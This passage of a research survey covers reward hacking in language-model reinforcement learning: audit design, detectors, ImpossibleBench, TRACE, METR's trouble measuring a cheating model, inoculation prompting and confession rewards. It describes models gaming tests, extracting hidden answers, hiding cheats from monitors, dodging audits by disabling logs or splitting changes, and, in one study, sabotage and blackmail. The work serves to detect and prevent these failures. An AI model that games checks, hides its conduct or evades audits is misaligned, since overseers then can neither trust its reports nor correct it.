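The condition assumes that audits are accurate and that an exploit always passes when nobody audits it. If an audit catches only 80% of exploits, the required audit rate rises from 45% to 56%, and if it catches fewer than 45%, even auditing every pass is not enough. If an unaudited exploit passes only half the time, the required rate falls from 45% to 40%.

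GRPO can cancel the effect of raising the penalty L, so a larger penalty doesn't always make up for fewer audits. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is an exploit and the other seven fail honestly. The exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 if it passes unaudited and −2.65 if an audit catches it, whether L is 1 or 1,000, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training therefore favours the exploit unless the overseer audits at least half of such passes. Applying the penalty after GRPO has computed the advantages would avoid this. But the penalty has no effect on the policy until an audit catches an exploit, and at an audit rate of 1%, an average of 99 exploits go unpenalized before the first is caught.

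### Mixing trusted and faulty rewards

Egashira and colleagues tested occasional trusted checks in their arithmetic task by replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. When the planted error had caused a plateau, one trusted step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the error rewarded the programming word, the same rate only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took one trusted step in every two.

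Even that looks like too few by the audit condition. The threshold here is 80%, because the perfect checker gives a wrong answer 0, so L = 0, and the models began by solving about 20% of the problems. But the condition assumes that the policy can't both exploit the checker and work honestly, and here it could. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and also learned to do the sums correctly. Once every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty checker passes them all and every advantage is zero, so only the trusted steps change the policy.

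The trusted checks therefore restored accuracy without removing the habit. That is acceptable when the trigger is a polite opening word, but if the trigger does harm, as editing the tests would, the trusted check has to penalise the trigger itself. The evidence is also limited, since Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

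### Choosing which problems to label

Some problems need a trusted check more than others. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without a full set of known answers. For most problems, they rewarded whichever answer was most common among the model's own attempts. This worked at first, but when the most common answer is wrong, rewarding it makes the model give it more often, and the runs eventually collapsed. They then obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems.

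They measure the value of a correct answer by how much it changes the advantages, which they call the corrective advantage gap:

gap = √Σ(A_i − Ã_i)²,

where A_i is the advantage of attempt i under the correct answer and Ã_i its advantage under the majority's. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on an answer. If they are right, the gap is 0 and the label is wasted. If they are wrong and so are the other three, the gap is 2.83. If they are wrong and the other three are all right, every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap is 5.66. The most valuable labels are therefore for problems that the policy sometimes solves but gets wrong more often in the same way.

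Calculating the gap requires the label, so their method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE keeps the majority's answer where it is most likely to be correct. Another predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE gets labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others from training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models of three sizes.

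| Source of the answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% labelled at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% labelled by true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling randomly chosen problems did not prevent the collapse, though the scores stayed above the untrained model's, probably because the aim was to get the best checkpoint from each run. Random selection does little because it leaves most of the wrong answers uncorrected. If the majority is wrong on 30% of problems, labelling a random fifth of all problems still leaves 24% with a wrong answer. Using the same number of labels only on problems the majority got wrong would leave 10%.

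Targeting was only part of CARE's advantage. For the smallest model, choosing which problems to label by the true gap did no better than choosing at random when the majority's answers were kept for the rest. Wang and colleagues found that training on the labelled problems alone beat keeping the majority's answers for every other selection method they tried, including random choice. An overseer with few trusted checks may therefore do better to discard doubtful rewards than to train on them. It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to gaming, because the errors here were wrong majorities, not exploits in a verifier.

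Labelling the problems on which the model's answers varied most gave no consistent gain over choosing problems at random. This rule can miss the most damaging cases, in which most of the model's answers agree on the same wrong one. It can also lead to worse labels. In experiments on ordinary classification, *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found that the most uncertain examples were also the hardest for people to label correctly. The audit condition assumes that audits are accurate, which may therefore be least true of the attempts an overseer most wants to check.

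### Random and predictable inspection

The audit condition also assumes that the agent cannot tell which attempts the overseer will audit. Suppose L = 1, q = 0.6 and the overseer audits half the tasks. With random audits, always exploiting earns 0 on average and honest work earns 0.6. If the agent knows which half the overseer will audit, it can work honestly on that half and exploit the rest, for an average of 0.8. Raising L doesn't help, because the agent never exploits a task that will be audited.

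Egashira and colleagues used their perfect checker on a fixed schedule, but the policy could not adjust to it because it had no information about the step number. The danger in training is that the policy may see a cue that predicts which attempts will be audited. If the overseer audits only long programs, the policy can learn to cheat in short ones, and if the overseer audits only programs that look suspicious, the policy can learn to make its cheats look ordinary. Targeting audits therefore makes them more predictable. One compromise is to audit every recognisable kind of attempt at random, at a rate of at least (1 − q) / (1 + L), and to use any remaining checks where errors seem most likely.

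Inspections can also deter bad behaviour so well that they reveal nothing about the agent. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation to find out whether the worker is good or bad. A bad worker can imitate a good one with effort, and the employer learns the worker's type only if a bad worker chooses not to. Suppose being hired is worth 1 to the bad worker, being fired −1, and staying on probation 0, while the effort of imitating lowers the worker's payoff by 0.2 per month. If good work produces a pass at monthly rate λ_P and poor work produces a failure at monthly rate λ_F, imitating gains the bad worker λ_P + λ_F per month before subtracting the effort, so the bad worker imitates if this sum exceeds 0.2.

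An employer who can commit to future tests keeps their intensity constant throughout probation, while one who cannot has to reduce it over time. Deterrence is enough for an overseer who mainly wants good behaviour during training, but a clean record under heavy auditing is weak evidence of how the policy would behave without audits.

### Learning to avoid checks

In the corridor with two coins, the best policy is to collect the large coin without ever pushing the button. The best policy also doesn't seek monitoring in any of the monitored problems in Parisi and colleagues' experiments, because once the agent knows the rewards, monitoring only lowers its return. In Kazemipour and colleagues' grid, the best policy even switches the monitor off if it starts on. This is harmless there because the agent still earns the true reward whether or not it is observed.

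Letting an agent influence whether it is audited can do harm when the unchecked reward can be false. If an exploit earns 1 when it isn't audited and loses L when it is, and the audit probability is a, it earns 1 − a(1 + L) on average. An agent that lowers its audit probability by 10 percentage points therefore gains 0.1(1 + L), which is 0.2 at L = 1 and 1.0 at L = 9. Harsher penalties thus also give the agent more reason to avoid audits, for example by disabling a log, splitting a change into pieces too small to trigger a review or finishing when no reviewer is available. An agent that loses reward for each check it requests has a similar incentive, since it gains nothing by requesting one for an attempt it expects to fail.

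The overseer can choose which attempts to audit by a process the agent cannot affect, and deduct nothing from the agent's reward for the audits. It can also adopt Kazemipour and colleagues' pessimism and give the lowest score to any attempt that prevents a check. This pessimism removes the incentive to avoid checks but also rules out good actions whose results nobody can inspect. In one of their examples, an agent can take some gold bars or go left, where there may be a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but it can never see the result of going left. The pessimistic agent takes the gold even if the chest is there.

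## Tests that separate exploration, shirking and gaming

An audit shows whether an attempt deserved its reward. To correct a policy, the overseer also needs to know what behaviour produced the score. A failure can come from exploration or shirking, and a pass can come from a real solution or an exploit.

The table uses the programs from the earlier example to show what an overseer could measure. Each column describes a policy whose attempts mostly resemble one of these programs.

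| Measurement | Sorting program with a bug (exploration) | Working sorting program (successful exploration) | Empty function (shirking) | Listed outputs (gaming) | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | Low | High | Low | High | Passes from failures |
| Trusted reward | Low | High | Low | Low | Gaming from solutions |
| Variety of attempts | High | High at first | Usually low | Low once learned | Exploration from shirking |
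| Effort behind the result | High | High | Low | Usually low | Exploration from shirking, gaming from solutions |
| Observed reward after encouragement | Little change | Stays high | Rises | Stays high | Shirking from inability |
| Observed reward on new test inputs | Low | High | Low | Low | Gaming from solutions |

Comparing the two rewards exposes gaming, but the buggy sorting program and the empty function get the same scores on both. Variety and effort can help tell them apart, though neither is strong evidence, because a policy can return eight different useless constants and a good idea can make a problem quick to solve. As with Manso's likelihood ratios, a measurement is informative only if one behaviour produces it much more often than another.

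### A trusted score beside the training reward

The most direct test for gaming is to periodically score a random sample of rollouts with a trusted check that is not used in training, and plot the average score beside the training reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy has probably found an exploitable error in the reward.

A gap between the two scores is not enough, because random errors also produce one. With a false-positive rate a, a false-negative rate b and a true success rate p, the observed average exceeds the true one by

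a − (a + b)p.

For a = 20% and b = 10%, the gap is +17 percentage points at p = 0.1 and −7 points at p = 0.9. Random errors at constant rates therefore make the gap fall as the policy improves. If J is positive, they cannot make the training reward rise while the true success rate falls.

Gupta and Joshi describe several runs in which the scores diverged. In the logic puzzles where a model listed labels instead of stating a rule, this began at about step 250. With a fine-tuned language model as the judge, the training reward diverged from the trusted one near step 450. In a run that rewarded the majority's answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the training reward rose throughout. All three runs would have looked successful to a developer who checked only the training reward.

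*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automates the comparison for games and simulated robots. One detector learns the usual ratio of observed to true reward and flags episodes that depart from it. Another flags an episode when the correlation between the two rewards falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Four more check for signs such as impossible scores and unusual sequences of actions.

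On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the combined detectors' flags were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the gaming episodes (recall). Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.80, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for general-purpose anomaly detectors. However, the method needs a measure of the true objective for every episode, and an overseer with that measure could usually train on it directly.

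### Changing what should not matter

An evaluator stress test changes an answer in a way that should not affect its score, or removes something the score should depend on. The overseer then checks that the score stays the same in the first case and changes in the second.

Gupta and Joshi report an extreme version for language-model judges, in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Another audit tested whether checkers wrongly reject correct answers when they are rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

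These tests reveal weaknesses in the verifier, but not whether a policy has learned to exploit them. To find out, the overseer can make the same change to answers from before and after training. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.80, and rewording the answers lowers the untrained policy's score to 0.48 and the trained policy's to 0.65. The gain shrinks from 0.30 to 0.17, so about 43% of it depended on the wording. Gupta and Joshi report the same share for the policy trained on process scores. The overseer needs the untrained policy's answers for comparison because rewording can also make a good answer worse.

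### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed the expected output of one test, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the written description and stop if the tests were wrong, so an honest model should score zero and any pass indicates gaming.

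A language model wrote the altered tests, so Zhong and colleagues checked those for SWE-bench by running the original correct repair and an empty repair against them. They discarded a task if either repair passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, alongside 103 from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help lowered its pass rate from 54% to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

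These rates measure how readily a model cheats when honest work earns nothing, not how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. This doesn't contradict the finding that models cheat more when they solve few problems honestly. Every task here is impossible, so honest work earns nothing whether the original was easy or hard. A harder original only makes the code harder to understand, and a model may need to understand the code to cheat.

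A pass on an impossible task may not be gaming, so it needs checking. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, the models passed almost none of the tasks, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected requirements. Impossible tasks also cannot separate exploration from shirking, since both score zero.

### How little reasoning earns the reward

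Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of cheating, but the text may look like an honest solution even when the model got the answer from a leak. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much of the reasoning the model needed.

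Their method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought at several points and forces the model to answer at each one. The score is the area under the curve of average observed reward against the share of reasoning kept. Suppose a policy that solves the problem earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 when it keeps 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of its reasoning, while a policy that copies a leaked answer earns 0.8 at the first point and 1 at the rest. The averages, which approximate the areas, are 0.36 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues flag any score above the policy's average before training.

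The researchers tested TRACE with planted loopholes. In one, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's number. To identify attempts that relied on it, they replaced the number with a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1.

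TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues split the attempts into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the problem number as the leak. The clusters produced by the ordinary monitor did not reveal the leak.

Low effort does not prove gaming. A model can get a high TRACE score because it guessed a multiple-choice answer before reasoning, or because it kept writing after it had solved the problem. An honest policy that discovers a much quicker method might look the same. Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one distinguishes these cases from gaming, but only once the overseer knows where the leak is. TRACE also misses shirking, because an empty function earns no reward wherever the reasoning is cut off.

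### Reading attempts side by side

Monitors that read whole attempts detect cheating best on simple tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on *ImpossibleBench*. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating attempts on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. In one case, the cheating model kept an outdated setting it was supposed to replace and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

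Group-relative training already produces several attempts at each task, so a monitor could compare them. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether comparison helps detect gaming. They used 517 artificial records of coding sessions, 268 with some form of gaming and 249 without. A language model wrote the records, and three software engineers reviewed them.

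The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for gaming sessions and the F1 for harmless ones. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, scored 0.45 when given one session at a time and 0.63 when given ten together. If about half the sessions involve gaming, tossing a coin would score about 0.50, so reading single sessions did not beat chance by this measure. When given one session at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was never wrong when it flagged gaming, but it missed most of the gaming. It gained the most from comparing sessions, improving by 34 points.

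Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the models named the type of gaming they had found, and the scores varied widely by type. They were 0.6 to 0.95 for exploits visible in the code, such as altered tests, but 0.0 to 0.4 for exploits that depend on meaning or purpose, such as using leaked information or polishing the style of poor work.

Detection also improved as the share of harmless sessions rose from 25% to 90%. Comparison may therefore work best early in training, before an exploit has spread through most of the group. But an original honest solution also stands out from its group. The benchmark's harmless sessions resemble particular kinds of gaming, so the results don't show how often a monitor would flag such a solution by mistake.

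### Cannot or does not

None of these tests shows whether a policy that keeps failing could have done better. The easiest way to investigate is to take more samples. A policy that succeeds in 1% of attempts will usually fail all of eight attempts, but has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 512. If all 512 fail, its success rate is probably below 0.6%.

That rate describes the policy's current behavior. A policy that always returns the empty function will fail 512 times even if it can write the program. The overseer therefore has to change the conditions and see whether performance changes.

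Testing encouragement and information separately can help an overseer tell why a policy fails. Suppose the policy solves 2% of a set of problems. If giving it a larger token budget and asking for a complete attempt raises this to 40%, the policy could already solve many of them and was not trying. If the rate rises only after a hint to sort the string's suffixes, the policy lacked the idea but could carry it out. If neither helps, the policy may lack the skill as well, or the overseer may have chosen poor hints.

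A stronger test is to train a copy of the policy on a few worked solutions to related problems, then try it on new ones. A sudden large improvement suggests that the copy already had the skill, while a slow one suggests that it is learning it. Because the examples can teach the skill, the overseer can also give them to a similar model known to lack it, to see how much they teach.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) propose two signs of a hidden ability that fit these tests. One is that the policy succeeds when the prompt is reworded with much the same meaning, and the other is that it succeeds after a small change to its weights. They offer these as heuristics, and there is no agreed threshold for a "small" change. They also found that language models can be made to deliberately under-explore during training, though further training on worked examples quickly restored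 performance.

### When most flags are wrong

When gaming is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if the detector looks accurate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 rollouts game the reward. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct. If 20% of rollouts gamed the reward, about 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

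Precision measured on one set of attempts therefore doesn't carry over to another. Of the episodes that Shihab and colleagues used, 21.3% involved gaming. The detectors' precision and recall imply that they wrongly flagged about 6% of the other episodes. If 2% of episodes involved gaming, the same detectors' precision would be about 21%.

The 490 false flags are unlikely to be spread evenly, because many detectors flag anything unusual. The table shows one plausible split.

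| Kind of rollout | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 200 | 180 |
| Unusual honest attempts | 500 | 400 |
| All others | 9,300 | 90 |

If the overseer penalizes every flagged attempt, 60% of the penalties fall on unusual honest attempts. Even if the penalty only cancels the reward, an unusual correct solution earns 0.2 on average, compared with 0.1 for a cheat and 0.99 for an ordinary correct solution. The policy therefore learns to avoid the unusual method almost as strongly as the cheat, which undoes the effect of any exploration bonus.

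The same detector is much more useful for choosing which rollouts to audit. Auditing all 670 flagged rollouts would find 180 cheats, compared with about 13 from 670 random audits. The overseer would still need some random audits to find kinds of gaming the detector misses.

The test can also detect gaming in the run as a whole, from the share of rollouts it flags. It would flag 5% of rollouts if none gamed the reward, and 6.7% if 2% did. Over one of *DAPO*'s rounds of 8,192 rollouts, that difference is about seven standard errors. This comparison is reliable only if the rate of false flags stays stable, and a policy that starts exploring new methods could raise that rate without any gaming.

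### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

How evaluators treat suspected gaming also affects their measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, had this problem in June when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task would take a person.

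METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
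| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

Each way of counting the cheating assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Suppose it solves three of ten long tasks, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 43% if they are left out. If the model could have solved all three of the tasks it cheated on, 30% is too low, and if it could have solved none of them, 60% is too high. Leaving the cheats out also discards data, and METR had none left for several of its most informative long tasks. Rerunning the tasks where the model cheated,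 with the loopholes closed, would be a better test, for the same reason that new inputs expose a program that only lists the expected outputs.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

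### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

METR was partly reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training against a monitor can hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, and they expect penalizing high TRACE scores to have the same effect.

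A monitor is therefore more trustworthy if its verdicts do not affect the reward. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from the graders that score a model's attempts in training. METR counts this among the good signs about OpenAI's safety practices. But OpenAI has disclosed that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

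## What the agent is told and what it reports

An overseer can change who sees what without changing the reward rule, for example by hiding the chain of thought from the graders. The overseer can also choose what to tell the agent about its options and its grading, and how to treat the agent's reports on its own work. Economists have found that information alone can sometimes persuade people to explore.

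### Exploration without payment

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) considers a planner, such as a travel website, that advises one customer after another. Each customer chooses once and cares only about their own result, so nobody wants to be the first to try the less promising option. Only the planner sees the earlier results.

In their example, option 1 has a fixed value between −1 and 5, and option 2 a fixed value between −5 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. The averages are 2 and 0. The first customer takes option 1, so the planner learns its value. If the planner published that value, the second customer would try option 2 only if option 1 was worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone would stay with option 1, even if option 2 was worth 5.

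Suppose the planner instead keeps the value secret and recommends option 2 whenever option 1 is worth less than 1. A customer who gets this recommendation can infer that option 1 is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. Option 2 is also worth 0 on average, so the customer has no reason to refuse. The chance that the second customer explores doubles to one in three.

The third customer will accept a recommendation of option 2 in more cases, because it may mean that the second customer tried option 2 and found it better. That possible gain makes up for the risk of being the first to try option 2 when option 1 is worth between 1 and about 2.46. (Kremer and colleagues give 3.23 as the upper limit, but their own condition yields 2.46.) By the same calculation, the planner can get one of the first six customers to try option 2, whatever option 1 is worth. With only 100 customers, the planner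 would stop exploring if option 1 was worth more than about 4.1, because the likely gain to later customers would be too small.

The method fails if customers know that option 1 is always worth more than option 2's average. It would therefore fail for the earlier options A and B. A is worth exactly 0.60 and B averages 0.50, so nothing the planner could have learned about A would make B the better choice.

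Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extend the idea to noisy results. After some trials of option 1, their planner divides the customers into groups of L. In each group, one customer chosen at random tries option 2, and the rest get whichever option looks better after those trials. Customers are willing to follow the recommendation if

L ≥ 1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / G,

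where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values that customers expect in advance. G is the chance that the trials favour option 2 multiplied by the average gain from switching to it in those cases.

For example, suppose A has an 80% chance of being worth 0.70 and a 20% chance of being worth 0.20, so it still averages 0.60, and the early trials reveal which value is correct. Switching to B gains 0.30 when A is worth 0.20, so G = 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and L must be at least 2.7. A customer who follows a recommendation for B gains 0.05 on average in groups of four, but would lose about 0.03 in groups of two. If A still averaged 0.60 but had only a 2% chance of being worth 0.20, the groups would need at least 18 customers.

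Mansour and colleagues prove that a planner can adapt any standard learning algorithm in this way and slow it down by a constant factor, though that factor can be arbitrarily large depending on what customers believe at the start. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds that there are some options that customers will never try under any such scheme.

### Telling the agent what the work is worth

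A principal can also use information to motivate effort. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) gives the example of a laboratory head who knows better than a junior researcher how much credit a project will bring. Suppose that, net of effort, finishing a valuable project is worth 1 to the researcher, finishing a worthless one is worth −1, and 30% of projects are valuable. A researcher who knows only these figures expects −0.4 from a project and doesn't start it. If the head always reveals whether a project is valuable, the researcher works on the 30% that are.

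The head can do better by recommending every valuable project and three sevenths of the worthless ones. Half of the recommended projects are then valuable, so the researcher is just willing to work on them, and works on 60% of all projects. Liu finds that spreading the disclosure over time can help further in two cases. A head who is less patient than the researcher can gain by revealing nothing until a fixed date and then revealing everything. If valuable projects tend to finish sooner, the researcher grows pessimistic as time passes without success, and later disclosure helps however patient the head is.

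All three models assume that the agent knows the disclosure rule, trusts the principal to follow it, and works out what each message implies.

### What a policy learns from a recommendation

An overseer can tell a policy to explore by putting "try method B" in the prompt, but training can still teach the policy to ignore the instruction. If half of the attempts in a group follow it and earn an average reward of 0.50, while the other half use method A and average 0.60, the update makes the policy less likely to follow the instruction.

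The condition from Mansour and colleagues may therefore apply to a policy that never reasons about the overseer. Suppose the overseer also gives the instruction on tasks where it knows B is better, in the same proportions as in the groups of four. Following the instruction then earns 0.05 more on average, and the policy can learn this from its scores alone. The policy must be unable to tell the two kinds of task apart, or it will learn to follow the instruction only where B is better.

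Current language models seem less reliable at reasoning about the source of a message. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) asked three large language models whether reported rewards had suddenly changed because the world had changed or because the reporter had broken. One line of a verified record settled the question, but the models often failed to use it. One model's answers depended on which letter stood for "honest". The test was narrow, with one-letter answers, but it required the kind of inference that the economic models assume.

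### Permission to use an exploit

Developers have had more success telling a model how to regard its grading. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model treats cheating as forbidden, so rewarding a cheat also reinforces breaking rules in general. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that permits or requests the cheat, then remove the instruction after training. With the instruction in place, cheating doesn't break the rules, so rewarding it should reinforce rule-breaking less.

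The instruction may also reduce how much training changes the model. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts normally and in 90% with permission. If training with permission raises the 90% to 99%, the odds of cheating increase by a factor of 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. Even if all of this change carried over to prompts without permission, the odds there would rise only from 1:99 to 1:9. The model would then cheat in 10% of attempts without permission, compared with 99% if it had been trained to that rate without permission.

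*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) was one of two papers that introduced the method, which they applied to training on fixed examples. Anthropic then tested it in reinforcement learning, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study that learned to exploit programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Of the remedies Anthropic tried, inoculation prevented this most reliably, although the models still cheated during training.

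Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could cheat by listing the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two invented scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly 100% of attempts. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without inoculation, but were close to those of models that never learned to cheat when inoculation was used.

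*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists five versions of the wording, ranging from a request to cheat at every opportunity to a warning that only dangerously misaligned systems do so. Khalifa and colleagues only added a sentence to their arithmetic puzzle saying that the test would pass if the model did "this" without errors. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time during training, but hardly ever once the sentence was removed.

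### When permission makes things worse

Giving a model permission to use an exploit can make the exploit more common, even though the permission is meant to contain it. If permission raises the share of attempts that involve cheating from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one cheat rises from less than one in a thousand to 57%. Once every attempt in a group is a successful cheat, the model also stops learning to solve the task. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that inoculation can speed up cheating.

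One reply is that the method is for exploits the policy would probably find anyway. Repairing the tests is better when the developer can do it, and it also kept misalignment low in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Another reply is a variant called recontextualization, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes in its review of this research. The model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The permission therefore can't affect which attempts the model produces in that round, though it still changes what the model learns from them.

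The evidence for inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed. Africa and Holmes cite work in which it gave only partial protection against reward hacking, and other work that attributes part of its effect to training with any fixed prompt. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic has still used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

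Another weakness is that a user can type the permission back in. Africa and Holmes tested this on models trained to write programs that list the expected outputs. The table shows the percentage of programs in which the models cheated. "Inoculated" refers to a version of the method that adds clean examples to the training data.

| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, not asked to cheat | 96.3 | 98.5 | 87.1 |
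| Inoculated, not asked to cheat | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Inoculated, asked to cheat | 75.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Inoculated with a new token, asked to cheat | 29.7 | 73.7 | 10.4 |
| Before training, asked to cheat | 31.5 | 96.9 | 40.1 |

The fourth row is their proposed solution. They teach a model a new token that stands for the unwanted behaviour, use the token as the permission during training, and delete it before release so that users cannot type it. This worked well for Qwen and OLMo, while Gemma mostly followed requests to cheat even before training. The method hides the behaviour without removing it. In tests with harmful advice, an attacker with access to the model's weights could still bring part of the behaviour back in Gemma and OLMo. The method also failed to contain sycophancy and harassment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment that still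 appears when particular cues are present.

Permission was much less effective when it was given long before the reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore did not predict what it would learn from being rewarded for cheating.

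*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they received. The aim is for the model to learn how its behaviour should change under better evaluation, instead of separating the cheating from its normal behaviour. So far, only two deliberately small experiments support this approach.

### Rewarding the report separately

An overseer can also ask the agent whether it cheated, but the answer will be of little use if admitting to cheating lowers the reward. Suppose a cheat earns 1 if undetected and 0 if caught, a monitor catches 30% of cheats, and an admission always cancels the reward. Denying the cheat then earns 0.7 on average, while admitting it earns 0. Training therefore teaches the policy to conceal its cheating as long as the monitor misses some cheats.

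OpenAI's work on confessions (2025) removes this conflict. The model answers, then writes a separate report on its own conduct. Training rewards the report for honesty, regardless of the answer's score, so a model that cheated keeps its task reward if it admits the cheat. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reports seldom missed misbehaviour. The reward for the report must not affect the answer either. If the model got extra reward for admitting faults and that reward was also used to train the answer, it could learn to commit faults in order to admit them.

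Confessions don't discourage cheating, because the cheat still earns its full reward. The overseer can use them to decide which tests to repair or which attempts to inspect. If the overseer then deducts reward from the attempts in which the model confessed to cheating, the model again has an incentive to conceal it.

The overseer also needs some way to judge whether a report is honest. Suppose a report earns 1 if it agrees with a grader's verdict and 0 otherwise. Let c be the chance that the grader confirms a cheat the model has admitted, and d the chance that it finds one the model has denied. After cheating, the model earns c for admitting it and 1 − d for denying it, so admission pays if

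c + d > 1.

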